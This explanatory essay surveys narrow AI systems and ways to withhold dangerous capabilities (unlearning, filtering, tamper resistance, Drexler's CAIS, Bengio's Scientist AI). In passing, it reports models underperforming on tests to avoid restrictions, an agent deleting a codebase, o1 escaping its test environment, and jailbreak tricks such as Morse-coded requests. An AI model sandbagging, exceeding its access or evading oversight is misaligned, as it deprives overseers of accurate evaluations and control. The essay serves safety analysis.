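# Limiting what an AI system can do: narrow systems and the blocking of dangerous capabilities

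## What is a capability profile, and how could a developer control it?

A general-purpose AI model learns from broad data and performs many unrelated tasks, such as translating letters, writing software and answering questions about virology. Most safety work on such models concerns what they tend to do, but a smaller line of work concerns what they are able to do. Some of its proponents want narrow systems, which are competent in only one field or a few. Others would keep the general model and remove selected abilities, such as designing pathogens or writing exploits (code that uses a flaw in a program to break into it).

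Both groups want to control a system's capability profile, meaning how well it performs on each kind of task. This is hard because of transfer, where training on one kind of task often improves performance on another. A model that becomes better in general may therefore also become better at tasks its developer left out.

### How a model comes by its abilities

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes the usual stages of building a model. Developers first collect and clean text, images and other material from across the internet. In pretraining, the first stage of training, they run billions or trillions of these examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that turn an input into an output) until the model has learned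 a broad base of information. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

Post-training then shapes the result into a product. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. A developer might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and an algorithm rewards the good ones and penalises the bad. Human raters can judge the outputs, as can automatic checks for mathematics and code. Finally, the developer puts the model inside a larger system, with a chat window, web access and perhaps a filter that blocks harmful questions and answers.

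Developers choose the data and rewards used to train a system, and its abilities follow from these in ways that, as Bengio and colleagues note, researchers do not yet fully understand. Because developers do not choose abilities directly, controlling the capability profile means tracing an unwanted ability back to the data, rewards or parameters that produce it.

### Measuring a profile

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for this purpose. Most of them cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, or branches of knowledge. A language model rates how much of each a test question requires, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. The researchers tested 15 language models on questions rated this way. They then used the change in each model's success rate as the requirement rose to estimate its ability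 on each scale.

Their illustration uses four scales. A system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) attempts a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system exceeds the demands on three scales but will probably fail, because the task needs a 4 on the second scale and the system has a 2. A developer who withholds a capability is likewise trying to create a single deficit, in an ability that the dangerous task requires.

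It is less clear whether a developer can change a real profile like that. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight broad abilities for a set of AI systems. The profiles had much the same shape and differed mainly in overall level, with language and factual memory among the strongest abilities and planning among the weakest. This pattern would be expected if general training improves all abilities together, which would make it harder to remove one selectively. But similar training recipes could also produce it, and eight categories are too coarse to show whether a model lacks a specific ability, such as writing exploits.

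Zhou and colleagues found somewhat more room to change a profile's shape through training. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size, but models built to reason at length before answering did better on logic and quantitative problems. These models also did better at understanding people's beliefs and at social tasks generally. This somewhat surprised the researchers, and it looks like the gains from reasoning training carried over.

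### What a system can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. Propensities include caution, flattery of the user and readiness to go along with a harmful request.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, gave the difference a mathematical form. They start from a standard model in the theory of testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

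$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, and $a$ sets how sharply success responds to the gap between them. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability always raises it. Too much of a propensity can hurt, however, so for propensities they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

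$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ mark the ends of the range in which the system does well, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. One of their examples is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The middle offer is worth the most on average (15 dollars), and a system that is reckless or too timid will miss it.

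The researchers used prompts to push models along these scales, and models from six families shifted measurably. The tendencies were mild, such as a preference for red over blue, and developers intend the effects of safety training to be harder to shift. Still, how easily prompts changed these tendencies fits the wider experience with refusals.

Developers fine-tune their models to decline harmful requests and put filters around them. Both measures limit when a model uses an ability, but the ability stays in the parameters, and people keep finding ways to reach it. Attackers have written requests in Morse code, or split a request for help stealing a car into two innocent-sounding questions about ignition wiring. Many newer models resist most of these tricks, and developers have made attacks much more laborious. Even so, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*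 (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that one competition produced over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial systems. Both measures are weaker when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters and fine-tune the refusals away.

The argument for withholding a capability is that a successful attack would matter much less if the model had little for the attacker to unlock. But withholding capabilities also makes testing harder, because evaluators have to show that the capability is absent. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A poor performance can mean that the model lacks the competence, or only that the test didn't bring it out. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models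 scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. Evaluators therefore try to draw out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation, by using better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and sometimes fine-tuning. The more thorough the elicitation, the more reliable a finding that the model lacks a capability.

### Three dimensions to limit

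A developer can restrict more than a system's subject matter. In their research agenda, Casper and Mindermann use three dimensions from *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre: autonomy (acting without a person's direction), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (skill within a given domain). Risk generally rises along each dimension, and systems high on all three are the hardest to align or control.

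Casper and Mindermann give examples of systems with only one or two of the three properties. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in its domain but has neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but has little generality or intelligence. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have both autonomy and intelligence, but they consider its loss-of-control risk negligible because its competence would be so narrow.

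That verdict covers only one kind of danger. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Their three conditions for it are sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. In misuse, a person supplies the intention, so the model needs no harmful tendencies of its own. It only needs an ability the person lacks, and it must either help when asked or be made to help. The limits on autonomy, generality and intelligence reduce these two dangers to different degrees.

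Casper and Mindermann would limit autonomy through sandboxing, which restricts the files, websites and tools that an AI agent can access. They motivate it with the case of an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. Sandboxing lowers the risk of such accidents and removes some of the opportunities for loss of control. It does little to stop a person who only wants instructions and will carry them out themselves. It differs somewhat from the other methods because it changes the model's environment and leaves its abilities unchanged.

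Low generality reduces the risk of losing control of a system because a runaway system would need several abilities together. Bengio and colleagues list planning, deception, persuasion, evasion of oversight and awareness of its own situation among the abilities it might need, and a system that only predicts protein shapes lacks nearly all of them. The risk of misuse depends on which field the system is good at. A narrow system that excelled at designing viruses would be easy to control but very dangerous if someone used it to cause harm.

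Casper and Mindermann's own method for limiting generality is unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses a capability it already has. "Limiting generality" is an awkward description of this, because a model that has lost its knowledge of biohazards can still translate, program and plan, so it remains a general model with one capability missing from its profile. Losing that knowledge lowers the risk of biological misuse but does almost nothing about loss of control. Removing the ability to write exploits might do more to prevent loss of control, since a system trying to stay out of human reach could use hacking.

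Limiting intelligence means using a weaker system wherever one is good enough. People often ask chat systems for simple facts, summaries or ideas, none of which needs the strongest model available. A weaker model is less able to help someone do harm or to escape human control, so this limit reduces both risks, but it rules out work that needs a strong model. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea an early name, "stunting", in *Superintelligence* (2014). He proposed limiting a system's internal capabilities, but warned that it would be hard to limit them enough for safety while keeping the system useful.

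### Where a developer can act

A developer has five main chances to shape the profile, roughly in the order in which a model takes form.

1. Choose a narrow design at the outset, and train a system on one field's data for one kind of output. The engineer Eric Drexler and Aguirre have both argued for building more of AI this way.
2. Leave things out of a general model's training. Data filtering removes documents about the withheld capability before pretraining; a developer can also drop certain tasks from reinforcement learning.
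3. Confine the capability while the model is learning it. Localisation steers what the model learns about a topic into particular parameters, which the developer can later delete or switch off.
4. Erase the capability afterwards, by unlearning.
5. Test the model at intervals during training, and stop when the withheld capability appears.

One drawback of acting early is that experiments on pretraining data are expensive and slow to produce results, as Casper and Mindermann point out. A developer who filters badly may learn of it only after paying for the training run. Unlearning is easier to try because the model already exists, but by then the unwanted ability may share parameters with many abilities the developer wants to keep. Stopping training gives up every other improvement that further training would have brought.

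None of the five solves the problem that much knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. Some laboratory protocols are equally useful to a vaccine researcher and an attacker. Someone has to decide whether to treat such material as dangerous, and the decision affects what the model can do for legitimate users.

### Two measurements of success

A developer who withholds a capability has to show two things: that the model performs poorly on the withheld capability even under serious elicitation, and that it has lost little on the retained capabilities, the ones the developer wants to keep. (Papers often call the corresponding data the "forget" set and the "retain" set.)

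The measurements have to be considered together. For example, suppose a developer wants to remove a model's knowledge of pathogen design and produces four altered versions of the model. The tests are multiple-choice with four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%.

| Version | Pathogen design | Medicine | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| A | 26% | 31% | 29% |
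| B | 74% | 81% | 78% |
| C | 27% | 55% | 77% |
| D | 28% | 80% | 77% |

Version A looks best if a developer considers only the pathogen column, but it does little better than guessing at everything. Version B does best in the other two columns but keeps nearly all of the ability that the developer set out to remove. A careless check would miss the severe damage to version C's performance in medicine, because if "other subjects" stands for twenty tests, C's average over all the retained subjects falls by only about two points. Such damage is likely to occur close to the withheld capability, where the dual-use material lies, so a developer has to look for it there.

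The target for the pathogen column is 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. A score of 5% would be a bad sign, because a model is very unlikely to score that far below chance unless it still has the information needed to identify the right answers. For tasks without answer options, the baseline is what a person could do without the model. Researchers run uplift studies to estimate how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities.

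That leaves version D, which looks like a success before any further training. Suppose a tester fine-tunes it on a few hundred pages of virology and its pathogen score jumps to 70%, while a comparable model that never saw such material reaches only 35% from the same pages. Version D then still had the ability, and a little training was enough to bring it out. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training a model withstands before a withheld capability appears or returns. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, a low score at release means very little unless the model is also tamper resistant.

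## Who wants narrow systems instead of general ones, and why?

Most people who argue for limited AI on safety grounds fear a single system that understands the world broadly, plans well and acts on its own, but they disagree about what to leave out. Eric Drexler first proposed leaving out most knowledge of the world, and later open-ended goals instead. Anthony Aguirre would not combine autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI that people can control, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants a system with very broad knowledge and no goals of its own.

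### Drexler's specialists

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) deliberately assumed a bad situation in which AI systems can already improve AI systems rapidly, nobody understands their contents, and companies will use them regardless. He also assumed that nobody has yet solved the problem of controlling a superintelligent agent, meaning a system that far exceeds people in ability and pursues goals by acting in the world. His plan for this situation has three steps: distillation, specialisation and composition.

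Distillation uses the AI's own skill at improving AI. Normally a developer would ask it to rewrite a system to be more intelligent. Drexler would ask for the smallest system that still works:

$$\text{Improve}(\text{AI},\ \text{AI},\ \text{smallest size}) \rightarrow \text{distilled AI}$$

The first entry is the system that does the rewriting, the second is the system it rewrites (here, itself), and the third is the measure of success. "MDL" in the title stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly something can be described. The rewritten system must still pass a broad range of tests after suitable teaching, so it has to keep its ability to learn, but it can lose nearly everything else.

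Distillation would remove vocabulary, for example, because it takes up space and a learner can pick it up later. Nobody can work out a Chinese dictionary by pure reasoning, so a distilled system that has never seen Chinese would know no Chinese. The same holds for history and most of biology. Mathematics and logic might partly remain, since a general learner probably needs them. Drexler expects plans for acting in the world to disappear too, because a specific plan has to contain facts about it.

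Developers would then copy this nearly empty learner and teach each copy one field, using material they had checked. A second round of distillation could remove the ability to learn, and restarting the system from the same saved state before each task would stop it from accumulating knowledge. Drexler's examples include systems that prove theorems and systems that design hypersonic aircraft. An aircraft design system might be superhuman at aerodynamics without any knowledge of language or politics.

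Such a specialist can solve only part of most problems, so the last step is to combine several. In his engineering example, one component discusses requirements with the user in words and sketches, and another turns them into a physical specification. Other components generate designs, test them in simulation and store the good ones in a catalogue. The components that do the engineering don't need to understand human language.

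It is hard to know what a specialist system could infer. A developer can list the material it has received, but Drexler concedes that the knowledge it could derive from informal facts about the world "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". The plan also assumes that learning ability can be cleanly separated from knowledge. Drexler cites infants as evidence, since a child can learn any language but starts with none. Large language models are less encouraging, because they acquired their general abilities by absorbing enormous amounts of text.

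### Comprehensive AI Services

Four years later, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) placed the limit on what a system does rather than what it knows. His model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), describes a world with many AI services, each performing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. Together the services cover everything a general AI could do, including developing new services, so no single system has to do it all.

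Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in text, puts out a translation, and then stops. It would translate better if it knew a great deal of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, and Drexler is happy for it to have superhuman knowledge of all of them. He expects training for quality and efficiency to focus all its computation on translating.

CAIS narrows a system in a very different way from the 2015 plan, because it limits propensity more than capability. A distilled theorem prover can't help anyone make a poison because it contains no knowledge of chemistry. The translator may contain plenty of that knowledge but have no tendency to use it for anything except translation, and someone who fine-tuned it might be able to make it use that knowledge in other ways.

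The services do lack open-ended goals and the ability to rewrite themselves. Drexler argues that developers would lose little by leaving these out. People value AI for particular results, such as a designed spacecraft or a proved theorem, and development services could build a system for each. A self-improving agent would need the same research and development abilities inside one opaque system, which would be harder to build and test. He still expects somebody to build a general agent "unless actively prevented", because many people want to and powerful services would make it easier.

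Opinions differ on how well CAIS predicted what followed. Clark (2026), in the newsletter issue *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would arrive as a collection of services. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a reassessment written more than four years after the report, objects that it neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers now adapt to many uses. Its author had understood the report to describe a separate model trained from scratch for each task in the economy. A commenter on the reassessment went further and saw a trend towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity.

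The objection about foundation models matters for safety because a legal assistant and a coding assistant fine-tuned from the same general model may both look narrow while sharing most of that model's abilities. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) admits that in 2019 he had no idea how strong and general language models would become. He has since added them to his scheme to coordinate smaller, specialized systems.

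His reason is partly that smaller models take much less computation to train. If developers increase a model's training data in proportion to its size, the computation needed grows with the square of the size. By his estimate, the computation used to train one model of 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 models of 5 billion. He acknowledges that this leaves out the work of choosing good specialisms and gathering expert data for them, which until recently made it easier to train one big model on everything.

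### Aguirre, Tegmark and the idea of a tool

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system whose autonomy, generality and intelligence all match or exceed those of the most capable people. He thinks people are so effective because they combine these three traits, and that a system with all three could replace people wholesale. He also thinks a version far beyond human level would be impossible to control, because nobody could understand or predict it. In an interview for TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, he contrasted such systems with tools that "sit there until you ask them to do something".

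The chapter *Engineering the future* proposes building systems that lack at least one of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. It rates systems with only one as the least worrying, such as an auction-bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) or the Go-playing program AlphaGo (highly capable). The proposal also allows systems with two, such as an "oracle" that is intelligent and general but only answers questions, though these would need major safety efforts.

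So the missing ability differs from case to case. AlphaGo lacks nearly every skill except playing Go. An oracle might keep all its knowledge and lack only the ability to act on its own, in which case nothing in its design stops it from answering a question about nerve agents.

Aguirre also wants people to make the important decisions themselves, and wants any system that acts with some autonomy to come with a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. He credits Tegmark and Bengio, among others, with exploring this idea, and says that such proofs currently work for quite short programs and simple properties. He accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer without AGI, but argues that humanity can wait and still get the benefits later, whereas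 it could not undo a catastrophe.

Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, uses "tool AI" more loosely. In his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, the term means controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. He argues that such tools could deliver most of what people hope to get from AGI. His criterion is control, so it doesn't determine how broad a tool's abilities may be.

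The phrase "tool AI" goes back at least to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, quotes his discussion from the early 2010s. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the result. On this definition, a tool could be extremely capable at every task, provided that it did not carry out the results itself.

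### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, takes that separation furthest. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part, a world model, generates theories that could explain the data. Another uses those theories to answer questions, and gives each answer as a probability that reflects how uncertain the theories are. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

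The Scientist AI design is a reaction to how developers train chat models, first to imitate people and then to please them. Bengio and his co-authors worry that a system trained this way may pick up human-like goals, such as preserving itself, or learn to deceive the people it is supposed to please. A Scientist AI would get no reward for the effects of its answers. If a user asks whether a drug will harm a patient, it should report the probability even if the user would prefer another number.

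They suggest using the Scientist AI for scientific research and as a guardrail on AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if that chance was too high.

A Scientist AI would therefore be strong in almost every capability and limited only in its agency. By itself, it would be a poor defence against misuse, since a system that explains disease well could also explain how to cause it. The limit on agency also depends on the training really producing a system without goals. Even then, a user could undo it by writing a simple program that repeatedly asks the system which action would best achieve some aim and carries out the answer.

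### Why narrowness might lower risk

The safety argument for narrow systems goes roughly as follows.

1. To cause a catastrophe on its own initiative, a system needs many different skills.
2. A narrow system lacks some of these skills and cannot readily acquire them.
3. Testers can examine a narrow system more thoroughly than a general one, because it performs fewer kinds of task.
4. A narrow system is therefore less likely to escape human control, and its developers are more likely to find its faults in time.

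The claim about skills is plausible for a system that escapes human control, which would need several abilities together. Smaller disasters require far fewer abilities. Branwen mentions the case of Knight Capital, where faulty trading software lost the firm about $440 million in under an hour in 2012. The software could only place orders, but it had direct access to the market and acted faster than people could respond.

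A system can acquire the missing skills only if it keeps learning. Drexler points out that learning and competence go together in people but can be separated in AI, where a released version can be fixed software. A fixed program limited to aerodynamics will not learn persuasion from its users. But this part of the argument applies only to systems that lack the skills, such as AlphaGo or Drexler's distilled specialists. His translator and Bengio's Scientist AI might already have the relevant knowledge, so the case for their safety must rest on their lack of goals.

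Drexler makes a good case that narrow systems would be easier to test. Testers can examine a component by itself, which is difficult when the same function sits inside a system that may have reasons to deceive them. They can also have independently built systems check one another's work. But Branwen notes that models trained on records of routine human work can fail in bizarre ways in situations the records don't cover, and Aguirre expects narrow systems to have exploitable weaknesses. Even a thorough test of a narrow system is therefore reassuring only if users keep the system within the conditions that were tested.

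### Narrow systems joined together

Suppose a company has five systems. One writes plans, another writes software, a third searches the web, a fourth drafts persuasive messages, and a fifth decides which of the others to call. None has all the skills a dangerous agent needs, but together they might. If they do, the argument that a system is safe because it lacks some of those skills would apply to each of the five but not to the combination.

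Drexler raised this objection to his own view in 2015, when he warned that people could combine specialised systems into one with "effectively unconstrained superintelligent capabilities". Connecting a model to other tools can greatly extend what it can do. In Biomni, a Stanford research system that Drexler describes, a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Drexler also observes that a coordinating model could direct enormous resources while having minimal capabilities itself, so testing it alone could be very misleading.

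Drexler argues that the way AI components are arranged can keep the whole system under control. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* takes as its model a human institution such as a space programme, in which planners, decision-makers and operating units have separate jobs and nobody runs everything. Several AI systems would compete to propose plans and would criticise each other's. People would choose a plan, and other systems would carry out pieces of it within fixed budgets. Drexler thinks the components would find it hard to conspire, because their roles set them against one another and their training differs. Aguirre, too, would permit a composite system that was both highly general and highly capable, so long as people could monitor how the parts worked together.

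In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes critics who doubt that such arrangements would survive competition. They argue that more powerful services are harder to keep safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that matches a unified agent. They also argue that many complex tasks don't divide neatly into subtasks, and that a developer would be at a serious disadvantage if people had to understand every component and every message between components.

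Drexler's forecast gives this last criticism some support. Much of his confidence comes from explicit interfaces, where a monitor can see what components send each other. Yet he expects models to move from exchanging text to exchanging their internal numerical representations, which is more efficient but which people can't read without further tools. His institutional safeguards might still work, but they would lose much of the visibility that makes them appealing. A safety case for a composite system must at least include tests of the whole system, with its tools connected, as well as tests of each part.

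### Danger inside the chosen field

Biological design tools, models that propose new proteins or genetic sequences, are the usual example of a narrow system that people could misuse. Such a model can design a virus without having goals, making plans or holding a conversation. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used Evo, a model trained on DNA, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect the bacterium *E. coli*. They built several hundred of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses pose no threat to people, and similar ones might one day be used to treat resistant infections.

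Chemistry provides an even plainer example of how a narrow system can be dangerous. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company described altering a program that normally avoided toxic molecules so that it searched for them instead. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

Advocates of narrow systems mostly accept that these systems can still do harm. Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can cause serious injury but won't turn on its owner as a pet tiger might. He notes that a malicious person with enough money could already try to hire a team of chemists, but would have to find people willing to do something illegal and plainly dangerous. AI could remove that obstacle. He proposes controlling access, with strict limits on which models developers may publish.

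A second reply is that a design is only part of a weapon. Someone with a dangerous sequence still has to make the virus, keep it stable and release it, and Evo doesn't help with most of this. The reply is reasonable if that person is an amateur working alone, but much weaker if they can also consult a general model that explains laboratory technique and interprets failed experiments. It is also little reassurance about skilled attackers, who may need only the design.

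### The pull from tools to agents

Branwen argues that even if people start with tools, they will turn them into agents, because agents are worth more and are also more intelligent. The economic half of the argument starts from the cost of keeping a person in the process. If a person's checks take up a fraction $h$ of the total time, and the software becomes $s$ times faster at the rest, the whole process speeds up by

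$$\frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{s}}$$

If staff account for a fraction $h$ of the delay in each decision, faster software can speed up decisions by a factor of at most $1/h$. A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay can at most double its speed, while a rival that removes the staff does not have this limit.

People who work with an AI system may eventually make the results worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, the players at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. As the programs improved, the players were left to choose among the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, according to Branwen, players increasingly won by exploiting human mistakes, including mouse slips.

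Branwen also claims that agency improves intelligence itself. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and use more computation on hard problems. AlphaGo first reached professional level by learning to predict moves in records of human games, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Branwen adds a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can match a tool wherever action doesn't help and beat it wherever action does. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop. The proof also compares only performance, not the harm an agent might do while learning or afterwards.

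Related arguments suggest that the tool itself could bring about the change from tool to agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most effective of them, so the best plan could be one that the AI carries out. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training for effectiveness tends to produce agent-like behaviour whether or not developers want it. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. They add that developers do want agent-like behaviour, because their customers want it.

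Drexler answers that the pressure to hand over control depends on the decision. The need for speed may force people to hand over tactical control on a battlefield or in a market. Strategic decisions allow more time and carry higher stakes, and people can evaluate advice before acting on it, so he sees little incentive to hand those over. Specialisation may also be commercially attractive in its own right. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, 2026) questions whether even humans are truly general and argues that specialised AI is the better direction for the field.

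Branwen's argument is also a stronger objection to general systems that don't act, such as Karnofsky's tools and Bengio's Scientist AI, than to narrow systems. He cites AlphaGo as evidence that acting makes a system more intelligent, while Aguirre cites it as an example of a system that is capable, narrow and easy to control. Both are right, because all of AlphaGo's actions were moves in a board game. A developer can use reinforcement learning to train a narrow system without giving it any way to act outside its field, and most of the internal choices on Branwen's list, such as which data to study, don't require such access either. With Karnofsky's tools or Scientist AI, users would already have a system that understood the whole job and would only need to add a way for it to act.

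## Can a strong narrow system be built at all?

The argument for narrow systems matters in practice only if developers can build ones good enough to use. In some fields they have done so for years. AlphaFold learned from protein sequences and laboratory-measured structures. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and became superhuman at each by playing against itself.

Specialized AI systems for biology are still improving. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off of Google DeepMind, announced a drug-design system called IsoDDE. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*, IsoDDE is twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins bind to small molecules when the structures are very different from the training data. The company has not released the model, and Scientific American reports that scientists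 building open tools can only guess how to match it. IsoDDE is good evidence that a narrow system can be strong, but outsiders can't tell how narrow its training was.

Driving used to be an equally clean example. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports that by December 2025 Waymo's cars had driven over 170 million miles with no human driver, with 82% to 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers over the same distance, depending on the kind of crash. But the system is no longer purely specialized for driving. *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes two components. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The other interprets complicated scenes, and Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to draw on Gemini's world knowledge.

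In all these fields, the questions and answers have a fixed form. A protein model takes in a sequence and outputs coordinates, without having to interpret a user's request. Each field also has large amounts of its own training data, in the form of measured structures, self-play games or driving records. Waymo turned to a general model for the part of driving that least fits this description. Understanding a handwritten detour sign, for example, requires knowledge that driving records rarely contain.

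Mathematics and coding have plenty of training material too, and a computer can often check the answers. But the problems are usually stated in ordinary language and can concern almost anything. Someone who writes payroll software has to know a little about wages and tax. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best models in both fields also know about Roman history and home cooking. Developers usually make specialists by fine-tuning general models. The paper's examples of this include DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes formal proofs, and a cybersecurity model built on Meta's Llama 3.1.

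In translation, Drexler's main example of a bounded service, general language models now also outperform smaller dedicated systems, according to Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*. The paper compared three models on a test scored from 0 to 1. NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model from 2022, scored 0.784, and the general model GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.830. TranslateGemma, a general model that Google trained further on translation, scored highest at 0.852, with about a fifth of GPT-OSS-20B's parameters. NLLB-200 is several years older, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

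### Why a narrow skill might need broad training

Developers may start from general models only for convenience. Michaud and colleagues looked for a case in which broad training is necessary, and found one in an artificial task about parity. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

Each input in their main experiment has 64 task bits and 4 control bits. Each control bit stands for a group of four positions among the task bits, and the network has to discover which positions these are. When one control bit is on, the correct answer is the parity of its group. When all four are on, the correct answer is the parity of all 16 bits together. Here is an example of the combined task:

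| Group | Bits | Number of ones | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1011 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0110 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1000 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1111 | 4 | 0 |
| All 16 bits | | 10 | 0 |

There are two ways to calculate the last row. Counting all ten ones gives an even number, so the parity is 0. Taking the parity of the four group parities, 1, 0, 1 and 0, also gives 0. A network that has already learned the four small tasks therefore only needs to learn one more parity of four bits.

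Learning the 16-bit parity directly is very hard because a network's accuracy doesn't improve until it has found all 16 positions. Flipping any one of the 16 bits flips the answer, so a network that has found only 15 of the right positions still does no better than chance. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four small tasks and the combined one. Of these, 27 learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks on the combined task alone. None learned it within 2 billion examples, even though they saw five times as many examples of it for the same amount of training.

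The networks had two hidden layers, so the first could compute the small parities and the second could combine them. With one hidden layer, only 19 of 40 networks succeeded, and they learned more slowly. Widening that layer to match the two-layer network's parameter count didn't help (16 of 40 succeeded). Still, even one-layer networks trained with the small tasks did better than two-layer networks trained without them, so the benefit of the small tasks can't come entirely from having a second layer to combine the first layer's results.

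The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in real fields. The effect is probably weaker in most of them, because partial knowledge of a real skill usually earns partial credit. Someone who knows half the vocabulary of a language can translate some sentences and improve from there.

The extra training was also not very broad, because the networks needed to learn the components of the target skill but no unrelated subjects. A developer who knew the components of mathematical skill could train on those and still get a fairly narrow system. But nobody has a list of the components for mathematics or coding, and training on everything is a way to include them without identifying them.

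### Three ways to make a smaller specialist

If broad training is necessary, a developer could still train a general model and then extract the skill they want. Michaud and colleagues tested three methods for this.

Pruning removes parts of a trained network. The researchers first divide the parameters into groups, such as all the weights into and out of one neuron. They then calculate an ablation score for each group $g$, which measures how much the model's error on the chosen field changes when they set that group to zero:

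$$s_g = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta) - L(\theta_g^{*})\big]\Big|$$

$L$ is the error on an example from the field, $\theta$ is all the parameters, and $\theta_g^{*}$ is the same parameters with group $g$ set to zero. They remove the groups with the lowest scores first and often train the remaining network a little more to repair the damage. In a language model, testing every group separately would take too long, so they estimate the scores from the gradient, which gives the effect of small changes in each parameter.

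The second method, the group-lasso penalty, makes a network easier to prune. The developer trains the model further on the chosen field, but adds a charge for every group of weights that is not zero:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \mathbb{E}[L(\theta)] + \lambda R(\theta), \qquad R(\theta) = \sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i \in g}\theta_i^{2}}$$

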